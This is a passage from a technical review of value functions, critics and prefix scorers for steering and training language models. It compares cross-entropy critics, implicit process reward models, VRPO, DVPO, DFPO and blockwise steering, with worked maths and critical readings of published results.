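Unlike squared error, cross-entropy penalises an error of a given size more when the true probability is near 0 or 1. Suppose a prefix has a 1% chance of success and the critic predicts 10%. Compared with a perfect prediction, the average squared error rises by 0.0081, the same as if the chance were 50% and the prediction 59%. The average yes-or-no cross-entropy rises by about 0.071 in the first case but only 0.016 in the second. Cross-entropy therefore trains a critic more strongly to recognise prefixes that will almost certainly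 fail, which fits the finding that the ordinary critic overrated prefixes likely to fail. This could also explain why even the two-bin critic helped the language model find rare solutions to hard problems.

*Start Classifying* offers two more explanations. With 101 outputs instead of one, each training example can push the network's last internal state in many directions rather than only along one fixed line. Smoothing also means the network doesn't have to match targets of complete certainty, which may make the last stage of learning easier. The researchers call these plausible mechanisms, not a full account.

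Switching to a cross-entropy loss adds no information about which steps in a response were good. In the TPPO experiments, training an ordinary critic with this loss barely affected how well it predicted the direction of changes.

### Learning from success or failure

When every response either succeeds or fails, a network needs no histogram. It can output one probability $v$ at each prefix and learn from the final outcome $R$, which is 1 or 0:

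$$\ell(v, R) = -R \log v - (1-R) \log(1-v)$$

FUDGE already trained its classifier in this way. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, prove that the loss leads to the true value of every prefix. The average loss at a prefix with value $V$ is $-V \log v - (1-V)\log(1-v)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{V}{v} = \frac{1-V}{1-v}$$

which holds only at $v = V$. The researchers prove the same for squared error.

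The proof assumes that the training responses come from the same language model whose prefixes the scorer will judge, and that the network can represent the true values. It applies to the average over all possible responses, not a limited sample. In the parity task of Rohatgi and colleagues, a network that can represent the values still has trouble learning them.

Random errors in the outcomes do little harm to this method. They shrink every difference between values by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$, so the prefixes keep their order. Averages of Bradley–Terry scores don't have this guarantee.

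Davidov and colleagues used the values to stop a response once its chance of success had fallen too low. Their scorer was a small two-layer network that read the language model's internal state at each token. The language model Phi-3 answered 16% of olympiad problems correctly. When the scorer stopped 90% of the responses, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. With a stronger model, the two methods reached 91% and 75%. These results depend only on the order of the scores, so the scorer had learned to tell promising responses from unpromising ones.

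The method also worked for avoiding toxic text, a task closer to harmlessness than mathematics is. When it stopped 30% of responses, none of the rest were toxic. The researchers suggest testing it on scores from a preference model in future work. Cross-entropy would still work for such scores. The loss above is linear in $R$, so a reward rescaled to between 0 and 1 can replace the outcome, and the best prediction is then the average rescaled reward.

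### Reward models trained on whole responses but used on prefixes

In mathematics, a process reward model scores each step of a solution. Collecting labels for the steps is expensive, and Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, proposed a way to do without them. Their implicit process reward model is a language model $\pi_\theta$ whose reward for a response is its log-probability compared with that of a frozen reference model:

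$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

A response's score is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, which is the implicit score of DPO. Training uses only complete responses, labelled correct or incorrect, but the same formula can score a prefix from the tokens so far. If the reference model gives an opening a probability of 0.6 and the trained model gives it 0.3, its score is $\beta \log 0.5$, or about $-0.69\beta$.

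The justification is an exact identity. Averaging over the reference model's completions of a prefix gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{p(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The exponential on the right is the ratio $\pi_\theta/p$ for the whole response. Multiplying it by the reference model's probability for each completion cancels the part of the denominator after position $t$. Summing over completions then gives the ratio for the prefix times the trained model's total probability for all completions, which is 1. The prefix score is therefore the soft value defined earlier.

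Yuan and colleagues trained such a model on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. It chose better solutions in best-of-K tests than a model trained on step labels estimated from rollouts. The rollout-based model's data and training took about 38 times as much computation.

But the identity holds for any pair of language models, including untrained ones. A prefix's score is therefore the soft value of the model's own rewards, which are correct only if the model scores all possible completions correctly, and training covers a tiny fraction of them. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many ways of dividing a response's total reward among its tokens fit the same final label. The model may put much of the total on formatting that happens to accompany correct answers.

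Their remedy, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every prefix. It divides the prefix's score by its length $t$:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{p(y_{\le t} \mid x)}$$

The loss at each prefix is $-\log \sigma(\bar v_t - m)$ if the response turned out correct and $-\log \sigma(-\bar v_t - m)$ if it didn't. With $m = 0$ this is ordinary outcome cross-entropy. The researchers set the margin $m$ to 5, which separates correct from incorrect responses more sharply but means that $\sigma(\bar v_t)$ is no longer a probability. At the minimum of the loss, a prefix with a 60% chance of success has $\sigma(\bar v_t) \approx 0.99$, although prefixes are still ranked by their chance of success.

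The comparison of the two approaches used four base models and two tests. In the first test, the models had to find the first mistake in a written solution. They were scored by F1, which penalizes both missed mistakes and false alarms. In the second, they had to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions.

| Base model | Finding mistakes, implicit model | Finding mistakes, IPVRM | Best-of-K accuracy, implicit model | Best-of-K accuracy, IPVRM |
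|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3% | 20.7% |

Training on prefixes helped a great deal with finding mistakes and much less with ranking complete solutions. The solutions in the mistake-finding test were written in a different style from the training data, so part of the improvement may come from the scorer relying less on format.

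Gao and colleagues then varied the weight of early and late prefixes with the smallest model. More weight on late prefixes raised best-of-K accuracy on one benchmark from 45.2% to 46.5%, and more weight on early ones lowered it to 43.1%. The effect was reversed for finding mistakes. Mudgal and colleagues weighted every position equally, so more weight on the final tokens might have raised their 63% somewhat, but it might also have made the scores that steering uses worse.

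Even IPVRM was poor at judging single tokens. The researchers cut off solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens at each point and completed every branch once. The change in score from adding a token correlated with success at only 0.02, no more than chance would produce with 2,500 branches. A single completion is a noisy measure and one token rarely decides the outcome, so even a perfect scorer would have shown a weak correlation. Still, token-by-token steering relies on these small differences.

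### Using the whole distribution to steer

HL-Gauss critics discard their histogram after computing its mean, whereas *Q♯* (2025) uses the full distribution. Like controlled decoding, it steers a frozen language model with a learned value function. But it scores prefixes by their soft value, because scoring by mean reward is not guaranteed to give the best trade-off between expected reward and the KL divergence of the whole response.

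A scorer that has learned the distribution of rewards over a prefix's completions can compute the soft value for any $\beta$, so one trained scorer works for every steering strength.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, soft values and means put prefixes in the same order but can steer quite differently. Suppose one token leads to a 10% chance of success and another to 1%, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Controlled decoding with $\lambda = 1/\beta$ favours the better token by a factor of $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5. With soft values the factor is about 10, the ratio of the two chances of success. Strong steering with soft values thus approaches the rule in FUDGE.

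In experiments on mathematics problems, *Q♯* achieved higher accuracy than controlled decoding at a lower KL divergence. The choice of score could matter more with preference rewards, where it can also change how prefixes are ranked.

Noisy ratings would be a greater problem for this method than for one that learns the mean. Random errors cancel out in a mean, but the exponential in the soft value gives more weight to overestimates than to underestimates. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, they raise the soft value by $s^2/(2\beta)$, which is 0.25 for $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$. This would do no harm if the increase were the same for every prefix, but if people rate some kinds of response less consistently than others, the method would steer towards those responses.

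## Value functions designed for noisy rewards

Three recent methods, VRPO, DVPO and DFPO, redesign the PPO critic so that noisy rewards do less damage to training. In their developers' tests on a dialogue task, ordinary PPO collapsed late in training while VRPO and DFPO did not, although ordinary PPO did as well or better early on. None of the three designs gives the critic any information about which of a reward model's consistent preferences are mistakes.

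### What a critic can filter

A critic averages out random errors in the rewards but reproduces consistent ones, such as an extra half point for every long answer. To leave out that half point, it would need either information from outside the rewards, such as labels from a trusted source, or a design that ignores length.

Errors that differ from prompt to prompt are easier to filter out. Suppose the answer key is wrong for one maths problem in ten. A critic can learn from the other nine that dividing by zero usually leads to failure, and it may predict failure for such a solution even when the key wrongly marks it correct. This works only if the critic hasn't memorised the faulty rewards, so there is reason to limit how much it can store.

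Even an accurate critic may not remove the reward model's error from training. If later rewards count in full and $\lambda = 1$, PPO's advantage is the recorded final reward minus the critic's prediction, as *EVPO* (2026) also sets out, so it still contains that error. Suppose two completions of a prefix are equally good, but the reward model gives one an extra half point. At the token where they diverge, their advantages differ by that half point whatever the critic predicts. With a smaller $\lambda$, the advantage depends more on the critic's estimates, so the critic can filter out more of the error. The training settings listed for the three methods don't include $\lambda$, so it is hard to tell how much error their critics could filter out.

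### VRPO's bottleneck and language losses

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, restrict how much information about the text reaches the critic's prediction. The critic compresses its internal state for a prefix $x$ into a list of partly random numbers $z$, and predicts the return from $z$ alone:

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

$$L = \big(\hat V(z) - R\big)^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu, \sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big)$$

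In the first term, $R$ is the critic's usual training target. The second term, the information bottleneck, equals $\beta$ times $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log\sigma^2)$ for each number in the list. This is zero if that number is pure noise for every prefix. With $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the factor multiplying $\beta$ is about 2.3. A feature of the text therefore gets through the bottleneck only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh this penalty.

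This should discourage the critic from memorising accidental details of individual responses. It doesn't protect against a consistent bias, because the bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the recorded return. In the simplest case, with a single normally distributed feature, the best bottleneck discards the feature if its squared correlation with the return is below $\beta$. In Wu's experiment, flipping labels raised the correlation between a reward model's scores and response length from 0.16 to 0.29, so the squared correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.08. With $\beta = 0.05$, the bottleneck would keep length only when the labels were noisy.

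VRPO's other component uses a frozen language-model head, the output layer that turns an internal state into probabilities for the next token. Zhu and colleagues attach it to the critic and add two losses:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \sum_{t \in T_{\text{ent}}} H(P_t), \qquad L_{\text{ppl}} = \sum_{t \in T_{\text{ppl}}} -\log P_t(y_t)$$

Here $P_t$ is the head's distribution over tokens, $H$ is its entropy and $y_t$ is the token in the response. The entropy is 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two tokens and 0.33 when it is split 90–10. The first loss makes the head's predictions more confident, and the second, based on perplexity, makes $y_t$ more probable. Each loss has a weight of 0.5 and applies only to tokens whose uncertainty is above a threshold, which is set so that about 80% of tokens are included.

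These losses add information from outside the rewards, but only about which text is likely. They can make arbitrary rewards harder to fit by keeping the critic's internal states close to those of a language model. They can't show that a fluent, padded answer has received too high a score.

Zhu and colleagues tested the components separately on four sets of maths problems:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
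|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.4% |
| Ordinary PPO | 39.5% |
| VRPO, bottleneck only | 38.5% |
| VRPO, language losses only | 39.3% |
| VRPO, both | 42.4% |

The paper concludes that the two components reinforce each other, since each one alone improves on the starting model. But neither alone does better than ordinary PPO. The largest part of the combined method's lead over PPO comes from a set of 40 problems, where a difference of 6.7 points is fewer than three problems.

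The researchers also checked whether VRPO's advantages fall on important words. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o extract keywords from each answer and counted how many were among the 20 tokens with the highest advantages. The share was 26.8% for VRPO and 24.0% for PPO, though PPO was ahead on two of the seven benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the values are accurate, because a keyword doesn't necessarily make the answer better.

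### VRPO and longer responses

The evidence that VRPO resists a consistent bias comes from dialogue training, where average response length rose sharply under PPO and GRPO but stayed between 94 and 95 under VRPO. Zhu and colleagues attribute the growth to a length bias in the reward model and conclude that a stronger critic helps resist it.

The result shows that the language model trained with VRPO did not exploit length, but not that the critic had identified length as a mistake. VRPO may have changed the language model more slowly, or made the advantages less dependent on the final reward. The model's dialogue score also fell by more than four points between step 100 and the end of training, while the length hardly changed, so length was not the only problem, and the critic did not correct whatever else was wrong.

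A direct test would compare the critic's predictions for long and short responses of equal quality. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with an ordinary critic for maths problems. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic's score correlated with length at −0.43. When the researchers used the raw score as a reward, the language model learned to stop reasoning altogether.

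The correction for length bias used 512 responses that a program had marked as correct or incorrect. It measured how the score changed with length within each group, subtracted this effect, and turned the result into a yes-or-no reward. This required trusted outcomes, which aren't available when a critic is trained only on a biased reward model's scores.

### DVPO's quantiles and uneven tails

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) predicts the whole distribution of returns, like the histogram critics of the previous section, but describes it by its quantiles. The quantile at level $\tau$ is the value that a share $\tau$ of returns falls below. In the toy example from the first section, "Yes" earns a reward of 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its quantiles are 0 up to level 0.75 and 4 above it. Their average is 1, the usual value.

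DVPO's critic has three output heads with 200 quantiles each, and averages them. The main loss for the quantile prediction $\theta_j$ with target $\theta'_j$ is

$$\big|\tau_j - \mathbf 1[\theta'_j < \theta_j]\big|\; L_\delta(\theta'_j - \theta_j)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. The Huber loss $L_\delta$ is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of extreme rewards. At $\tau = 0.9$, predicting too low costs nine times as much as predicting too high by the same amount, and this pushes the prediction up to the right quantile.

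Further losses shape the tails, meaning the lowest and highest tenths of the quantiles. Two of them match the average of each tail to the target. Another controls the spread:

$$L_{\text{shape}} = \big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{low}}(\theta) - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{low}}(\theta')\big]_+ + \big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{high}}(\theta') - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{high}}(\theta)\big]_+$$

The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ replace negative numbers with zero, so the lower tail is penalized only if it is wider than the target's, and the upper tail only if it is narrower. Zhu and colleagues think noise does the most harm in the lower tail, and they want to preserve the upper tail so that the language model keeps exploring promising responses.

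That division doesn't suit the errors that reward models are known for. When a language model exploits a reward model's bias toward long answers, the rewards are too high, so the error is in the upper tail that DVPO protects. One of the paper's baselines, a "robust Bellman" version of PPO, takes the opposite approach and uses the lowest of several estimates. This suppresses rewards that are too high, but Zhu and colleagues argue that it also suppresses real successes. Neither method can distinguish inflated rewards from real successes without outside information.

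Another problem is that each response supplies only one reward, not a distribution. DVPO calculates advantages separately for each quantile. If $\lambda = 1$ and later rewards are not discounted, the critic's estimates cancel and every target quantile equals the final reward. The target then has no spread, so the penalty on a narrow upper tail never applies. With a smaller $\lambda$, the targets have spread, but it comes from the critic's own predictions for later prefixes.

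DVPO also averages the quantile advantages into one number before updating the language model, so the tails affect that update only through the critic's training and this average.

### DFPO's flow of values

*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed set of quantiles with a flow. The critic draws a random number $x_0$ from a standard normal distribution and gradually moves it until it becomes a possible return. A network $v$ gives the speed and direction at every moment. Time in this process runs from 0 to 1 for each prefix and is unrelated to the position in the response. Repeating the process with 50 starting numbers gives 50 possible returns.

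For training, the method draws a target return $x_1$, places a point on the straight line between $x_0$ and $x_1$, and fits the velocity there:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad L = w\,\big(v(z_t, t, h) - (x_1 - x_0)\big)^2$$

Here $h$ is the critic's internal state for the prefix and $w$ is a weight. If $x_0 = -1$ and $x_1 = 4$, the correct velocity is 5, and at $t = 0.4$ the point has reached 1. Other losses pull the flow towards the critic's current average prediction, make different points on a path lead to the same endpoint, and shape the tails much as DVPO does.

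A flow can represent distributions with several peaks, but DFPO's best results came from a single large step instead of many small ones. Under the main loss, a single step removes the distribution. At $t = 0$ the point is just the random starting number, which contains no information about $x_1$. The best prediction of the velocity is therefore $\mathbb E[x_1] - x_0$, and one step leads to

$$x_0 + \big(\mathbb E[x_1] - x_0\big) = \mathbb E[x_1]$$

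The main loss alone would move every starting number to the mean, so for "Yes" all 50 would end at 1, and the result would be an ordinary critic that predicts the average. The tail losses work against this. Zhu and colleagues describe the single step as a filter that captures the overall trend and removes fluctuations.

The weight $w$ lies between 1 and 1.5 and grows with the sensitivity of the final number to the starting number. For a straight flow to a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, that sensitivity is $s$, so prefixes with more variable returns get more weight, which is unexpected in a method meant to resist noise. The paper first presents the weight as a way to reduce the effect of noisy supervision, then argues in its appendix that high sensitivity marks difficult cases that need stronger updates. EasyPPO, by contrast, gives noisy prompts less influence. Adding the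 weight raised DFPO's average accuracy by 0.1 points, less than the difference between random seeds.

### The noise in these experiments

All three studies use two kinds of imperfect reward for training. For maths and science, the researchers had a language model answer each question five times and treated the most common answer as correct. They kept the 31,209 of 39,000 maths problems on which at least three answers agreed, and the 10,075 of 26,529 science questions on which at least two agreed.

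Answer keys chosen by majority vote have systematic errors. Suppose a model answers 12 in 60% of its attempts and 15, the correct answer, in 30%. The vote will usually select 12, and training then rewards 12 every time. The true chance of success is 0.3, but the average recorded reward is 0.6, and it would stay near 0.6 with more rollouts. A critic could estimate the true chance more accurately only by applying what it had learned from problems with correct keys.

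Value functions designed for noisy rewards have limits. In one VRPO experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, only about 42% of the voted answers were right. Training with VRPO reduced the model's accuracy less than training with PPO or GRPO, but all three reduced it.

In the dialogue task, the language model answers phone calls on a user's behalf. The researchers trained a reward model on 36,000 labelled examples from their own dataset, Honor-Dialogue, and used its scores as rewards. GPT-4o then graded the trained language models with a fixed rubric. This setup is closer to the controlled decoding experiment, since a frozen reward model supplies the scores. But the errors in those scores come from the reward model's mistakes. The researchers did not vary the share of mistaken human labels, so the experiment can't show how much harm such labels do or how much of it a critic can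 undo.

*VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of noise in which 25% of the correctness rewards for maths problems were reversed. Its method derives values from the language model's own probabilities and has no separate critic. After training with noisy rewards, it averaged 35.9% across four benchmarks, compared with 32.2% for GRPO. With clean rewards and longer training, the figures were 39.5% and 37.4%. Each result comes from a single training run, and independent flips are the kind of error that averages out most easily. Still, reversing a fixed share of the preference labels before training the reward model would be a simple way to test VRPO, DVPO and DFPO on the kind of noise that Mudgal and colleagues suspected.

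### Conflicting dialogue results

PPO's dialogue results look contradictory. PPO ends at 40.1% in the VRPO study but scores 85.2% in the DVPO study, only slightly below DVPO's 86.8% and the starting model's 86.3%. Each score is the average of three rates, for completing the task, dealing with the caller's requests and conversing well.

The VRPO study used 80,000 conversations for training and tested the models on 11 service scenarios. The DVPO study used 50,952 conversations for training and tested the models on five domains, four of which were left out of training. In the DVPO study, training was stopped early because some methods deteriorated badly with more steps.

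The later DFPO study shows how much the stopping point matters. Its scores for PPO and the other baselines at step 500 match those in the DVPO study, which suggests that the DVPO table shows step 500. PPO had already peaked by then:

| Study and method | Start | First checkpoint | Second | Third | Fourth | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRPO study, PPO | 85.9% | 88.2% | 81.4% | 52.4% | 48.1% | 40.1% |
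| VRPO study, VRPO | 85.9% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 85.3% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| DFPO study, PPO | 86.3% | 88.8% | 85.2% | 68.4% | 61.5% | 60.1% |
| DFPO study, DFPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 87.3% | 86.7% |

In both the VRPO study (with checkpoints every 50 steps) and the DFPO study (every 250), PPO first improved the language model and then made it much worse. VRPO and DFPO largely prevented this decline, which is useful if a developer can't tell when to stop training. But VRPO's best checkpoint only equalled PPO's, and VRPO ended about two points below the starting model. DFPO never reached PPO's early peak, and neither did DVPO in its one reported result.

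If the new critics had separated good rewards from bad ones, they should have produced higher peaks as well as a slower decline. The results fit a simpler explanation, that they make training more cautious and so delay or reduce exploitation of the reward model. DVPO's 0.5-point lead over the starting model is also within sampling error for a test of about 3,000 conversations.

### Maths and science results

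The gains on maths are larger. The DVPO and DFPO studies both trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model on either science or maths questions. The table gives average accuracy on three science and factual benchmarks and four maths benchmarks.

| Trained on | Tested on | Start | PPO | DVPO | DFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Science | 3.0% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Science | Maths | 58.4% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
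| Maths | Maths | 58.4% | 58.4% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Maths | Science | 3.0% | 3.2–3.3% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

The science scores are too low to support a conclusion. GPQA, one of the benchmarks, normally offers four answers, so random guessing would score about 25%, yet the starting model scored 3.1%. Perhaps the test left out the options, or most responses failed to give an answer in the required format. A rise from 3% to 4% may then be due as much to better formatting as to improved ability in science.

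The maths averages depend heavily on two small competition sets, with 30 and 40 problems. After training on maths, DVPO led PPO by 20 points, or six problems, on the 30-problem set, but by only 3.6 points on a set of 500 problems.

DVPO's results also depend on its settings. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 39.6% over all seven benchmarks with a risk setting of 0.1 and 200 quantiles, compared with 37.3% for ordinary PPO. The average fell to 37.0% with a risk setting of 0.05, 37.4% with a risk setting of 0.2, and 37.6% with 500 quantiles. Each change removed all or nearly all of DVPO's lead over PPO. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results. If they also chose the settings that way, the main results will be somewhat too favourable.

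Quantiles alone did not improve results either. With only the basic quantile loss, the average was 36.6%, below that of ordinary PPO. As with VRPO, the published gain appears only when several components are combined.

Baseline scores also differed between papers. After training on maths, Reinforce++, a method without a critic, averaged 61.4% on the maths benchmarks in the DVPO study and 63.8% in the DFPO study. Four DFPO runs with different random seeds gave overall averages between 39.7% and 40.3%, so DFPO seems stable. However, the main tables use the best of the four runs, and there are no repeated runs for the baselines.

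DFPO's comparisons also leave out VRPO and DVPO, two earlier methods from the same group. Across the papers, DFPO beats DVPO after training on science but not maths. But with a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on science, DVPO averaged 34.5% and DFPO 33.8%. DFPO's more elaborate critic therefore has no clear advantage over DVPO's.

The three papers share a first author, several co-authors and two institutions, Fudan University and Honor Device. No other group appears to have published a test of any of the methods, so all the evidence may depend on the same reward model design, datasets and training code.

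### Accuracy on pairs remains unmeasured

None of the three studies reports pairwise accuracy, and nobody seems to have used these designs to train a prefix scorer for a frozen base model. The VRPO study reports that explained variance rose during training, but it measured this against returns that include the critic's own estimates. Qi and colleagues found this weakness in the measure.

The closest available figures come from the ordinary critic of Li, Li and colleagues. They measured its pairwise accuracy as the AUC within each problem, which is the probability that a correct response gets a higher score than an incorrect response to the same problem. The AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 during training, compared with 0.58 for always choosing the shorter response. On unfinished responses, it began near chance and reached 0.84 after 4,096 tokens.

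Those figures aren't comparable with the 63% reported by Mudgal and colleagues, because they come from tests where the rewards were exact and one response in each pair was plainly wrong. But the same measurement would work for the new critics. One could train an ordinary scorer and a VRPO, DVPO or DFPO scorer on the same responses and reward-model scores, then compare how often each ranks held-out preference pairs correctly, using labels from people who did not label the reward model's training data. This would also remove the effect of steadier PPO training from the comparison.

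## Steering generation with an inaccurate scorer

A prefix scorer that ranks only 63% of pairs correctly can still improve a language model's responses considerably, because steering can choose among many candidates. In the controlled decoding experiments, scorers this inaccurate helped a lot when used to choose between blocks of text, but helped little when used to adjust the probability of every token. Errors do more damage when the candidates are nearly identical, and can add up over a long series of choices.

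### What an accuracy of 63% is worth

Assume that scores and true quality are jointly normal across the base model's responses to a prompt, with correlation $\rho$. For two independent responses, the difference in score and the difference in quality then have the same correlation. They point the same way with probability $a$, the pairwise accuracy:

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \sin\big(\pi(a - 0.5)\big)$$

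An accuracy of 63% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40, and the reward model's 70.9% to about 0.61.

Best-of-K picks a candidate whose score is, on average, $m_K$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The candidate's quality is, on average, $\rho\, m_K$ standard deviations above the mean.

| Candidates (K) | $m_K$ | Gain at 63% accuracy | Gain at 70.9% accuracy |
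|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.70 | 1.08 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.93 | 1.43 |

With K = 16 candidates, the weaker scorer's choice would beat a fresh response from the unsteered model about 70% of the time, and the stronger scorer's choice about 79%. The weaker scorer achieves about two-thirds of the stronger one's gain at every K, but it would need 11 candidates to match the stronger scorer's best of 4 and roughly 180 to match its best of 16.

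These figures assume that the test pairs resemble the candidates the scorer will later compare. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show how much this can matter. They trained reward models to imitate another reward model, which stood in for human judgement. One of the trained models ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the responses came from its training dataset, but only 59% when they came from the language model it was meant to improve. The corresponding correlations are 0.73 and 0.27. In the controlled decoding experiment, the prefix scorers were probably more accurate during steering than on the test pairs, because they steered the same kind of Reddit conversations they had learned from. Their correlation with quality during steering may therefore have been higher than 0.40.

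Assuming a normal distribution is riskier at large K. The top-scored candidates are then unusual responses, and some may rank highly because the reward model overrates a flaw in them. Real gains can level off or reverse where the formula predicts steady growth.

But noisy test labels make a scorer look worse than it is. Suppose each annotator perceives the true quality difference plus a random, normally distributed error, so that mistakes are most common on close pairs. If annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, each one's perception correlates with true quality at about 0.81. Dividing by 0.81 raises the two scorers' correlations to 0.49 and 0.75, and their best-of-16 gains to 0.9 and 1.3. The full correction would be too large for a scorer that has learned the annotators' shared biases.

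### Tokens, blocks and complete responses

Mudgal and colleagues asked a larger language model, PaLM 2-L, whether steered responses were more helpful and harmless than unsteered ones, and plotted the win rates against KL divergence. Token-by-token steering helped little. Blockwise selection helped substantially with either prefix scorer and clearly beat fine-tuning with PPO, but best-of-K with the reward model did better still. Best-of-K also beat blockwise selection on summaries of Reddit posts.

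Some of the improvement came with longer responses. When the researchers added a penalty to keep the length constant, the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness fell.

The results were different when the goal was to make responses longer, a task on which the CD-Q scorer was accurate. Blockwise selection with K = 6 matched best-of-K with K = 50 in length and divergence. A simple model shows why six candidates can be enough. Suppose a response consists of $B$ blocks that contribute independently and equally to its quality. A perfect scorer that picks the best of K candidates for every block then gains $\sqrt{B}\, m_K$ standard deviations. For three blocks and K = 6 this is 2.19, compared with 2.25 for the best of 50 complete responses. The upper limits on the divergence are also close, at 2.88 and 2.93. Blockwise selection generates only as much text as six complete responses.

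An inaccurate scorer loses most of this advantage. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.40 with quality on complete responses, so its random errors are about 2.3 times as large as the typical variation in quality. If the errors are just as large on single blocks, the smaller differences between blocks are harder to detect. The table shows the gains for K = 4.

| Blocks per response | Upper limit on divergence | Gain, perfect scorer | Gain, inaccurate scorer |
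|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 10.2 | 4.12 | 0.44 |

With the inaccurate scorer, making more choices moves the output further from the base model but hardly improves it. The penalty is probably smaller in practice, because candidates that share most of their text should also share some of the scorer's errors. Still, the predicted pattern fits the helpfulness and harmlessness results, where Mudgal and colleagues found that smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate at a given divergence. They did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-K would disappear.

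Two further experiments suggest that best-of-K's lead over blockwise selection is not fixed. When the researchers used the CD-Q scorer with a larger base model, PaLM 2-XS, without retraining the scorer, blockwise selection did about as well as best-of-K. This is surprising, since the value of a prefix depends on the model that completes it. They also applied blockwise selection to a base model fine-tuned by DPO, where K = 8 did about as well as K = 32 on the original model at a similar total divergence.

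Blockwise selection can even beat best-of-K when the two are compared at equal computation instead of equal divergence. Quamar and colleagues scored both blocks and complete responses with the same small reward model, and asked GPT-4.1 to compare the results with unsteered responses. On Anthropic's prompts, blockwise selection had a higher win rate than best-of-30 for all eight language models, by 1 to 12 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rates were 78% for blockwise selection and 69% for best-of-30.

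Their method takes more samples for the first blocks and fewer for later ones. In a small test on 50 prompts, the variance of the candidates' scores fell by 46% from the first block to the second, and by more than 75% by the fourth. Choosing among candidates can therefore help most in the early blocks, even though early text is the hardest to score.

### How small errors add up

Even a slight error can matter if it favours the same token at every step. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a base model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, all equally likely, and a string succeeds if it contains no c. Steering should therefore produce a and b equally often. The scorer is correct except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. If the procedure multiplies each letter's probability by the score, as FUDGE does, it picks a with probability

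$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, steered strings of 100 letters contain 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, an excess of about half a standard deviation. Strings of 10,000 letters contain 5,238 instead of 5,000, an excess of nearly five standard deviations, so the steered strings hardly overlap with the intended ones. The excess grows in proportion to the length $H$, while the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{H}$, so the distortion is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it is nearly complete.

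Every steered string still succeeds, so the error here reduces variety but not reward. In a preference task, a consistent error of this kind could fill long responses with a phrase that the scorer slightly overrates.

In the other example, the scorer is always one step late. The base model writes random binary digits, and the reward is the share of 1s. At the chosen steering strength, ideal steering would pick 1 about 73% of the time. But the late scorer gives each prefix the value it had before its last digit was added, so both possible next digits receive the same score and steering leaves the base model unchanged.

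The late scorer would still do very well on complete responses. If 100 tokens contribute independently and equally to quality, a scorer that ignores only the last token has a correlation of 0.995 with the total. Under the Gaussian model, it would rank about 97% of pairs correctly.

This is an extreme case of what Mudgal and colleagues meant when they called good classification "necessary but not sufficient" for a reliable prefix scorer. Their accuracy test compares whole responses, while steering depends on comparing continuations of the same prefix. In the TPPO experiments, ordinary critics were little better than chance at predicting whether a response was improving or getting worse.

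The claim that steering needs good classification holds less strictly. Scorers with 63% accuracy gave substantial gains in blockwise selection. Steering also uses the score of a complete response only for its last choice, and a developer could leave that choice to the reward model.

### Correcting mistakes by backtracking

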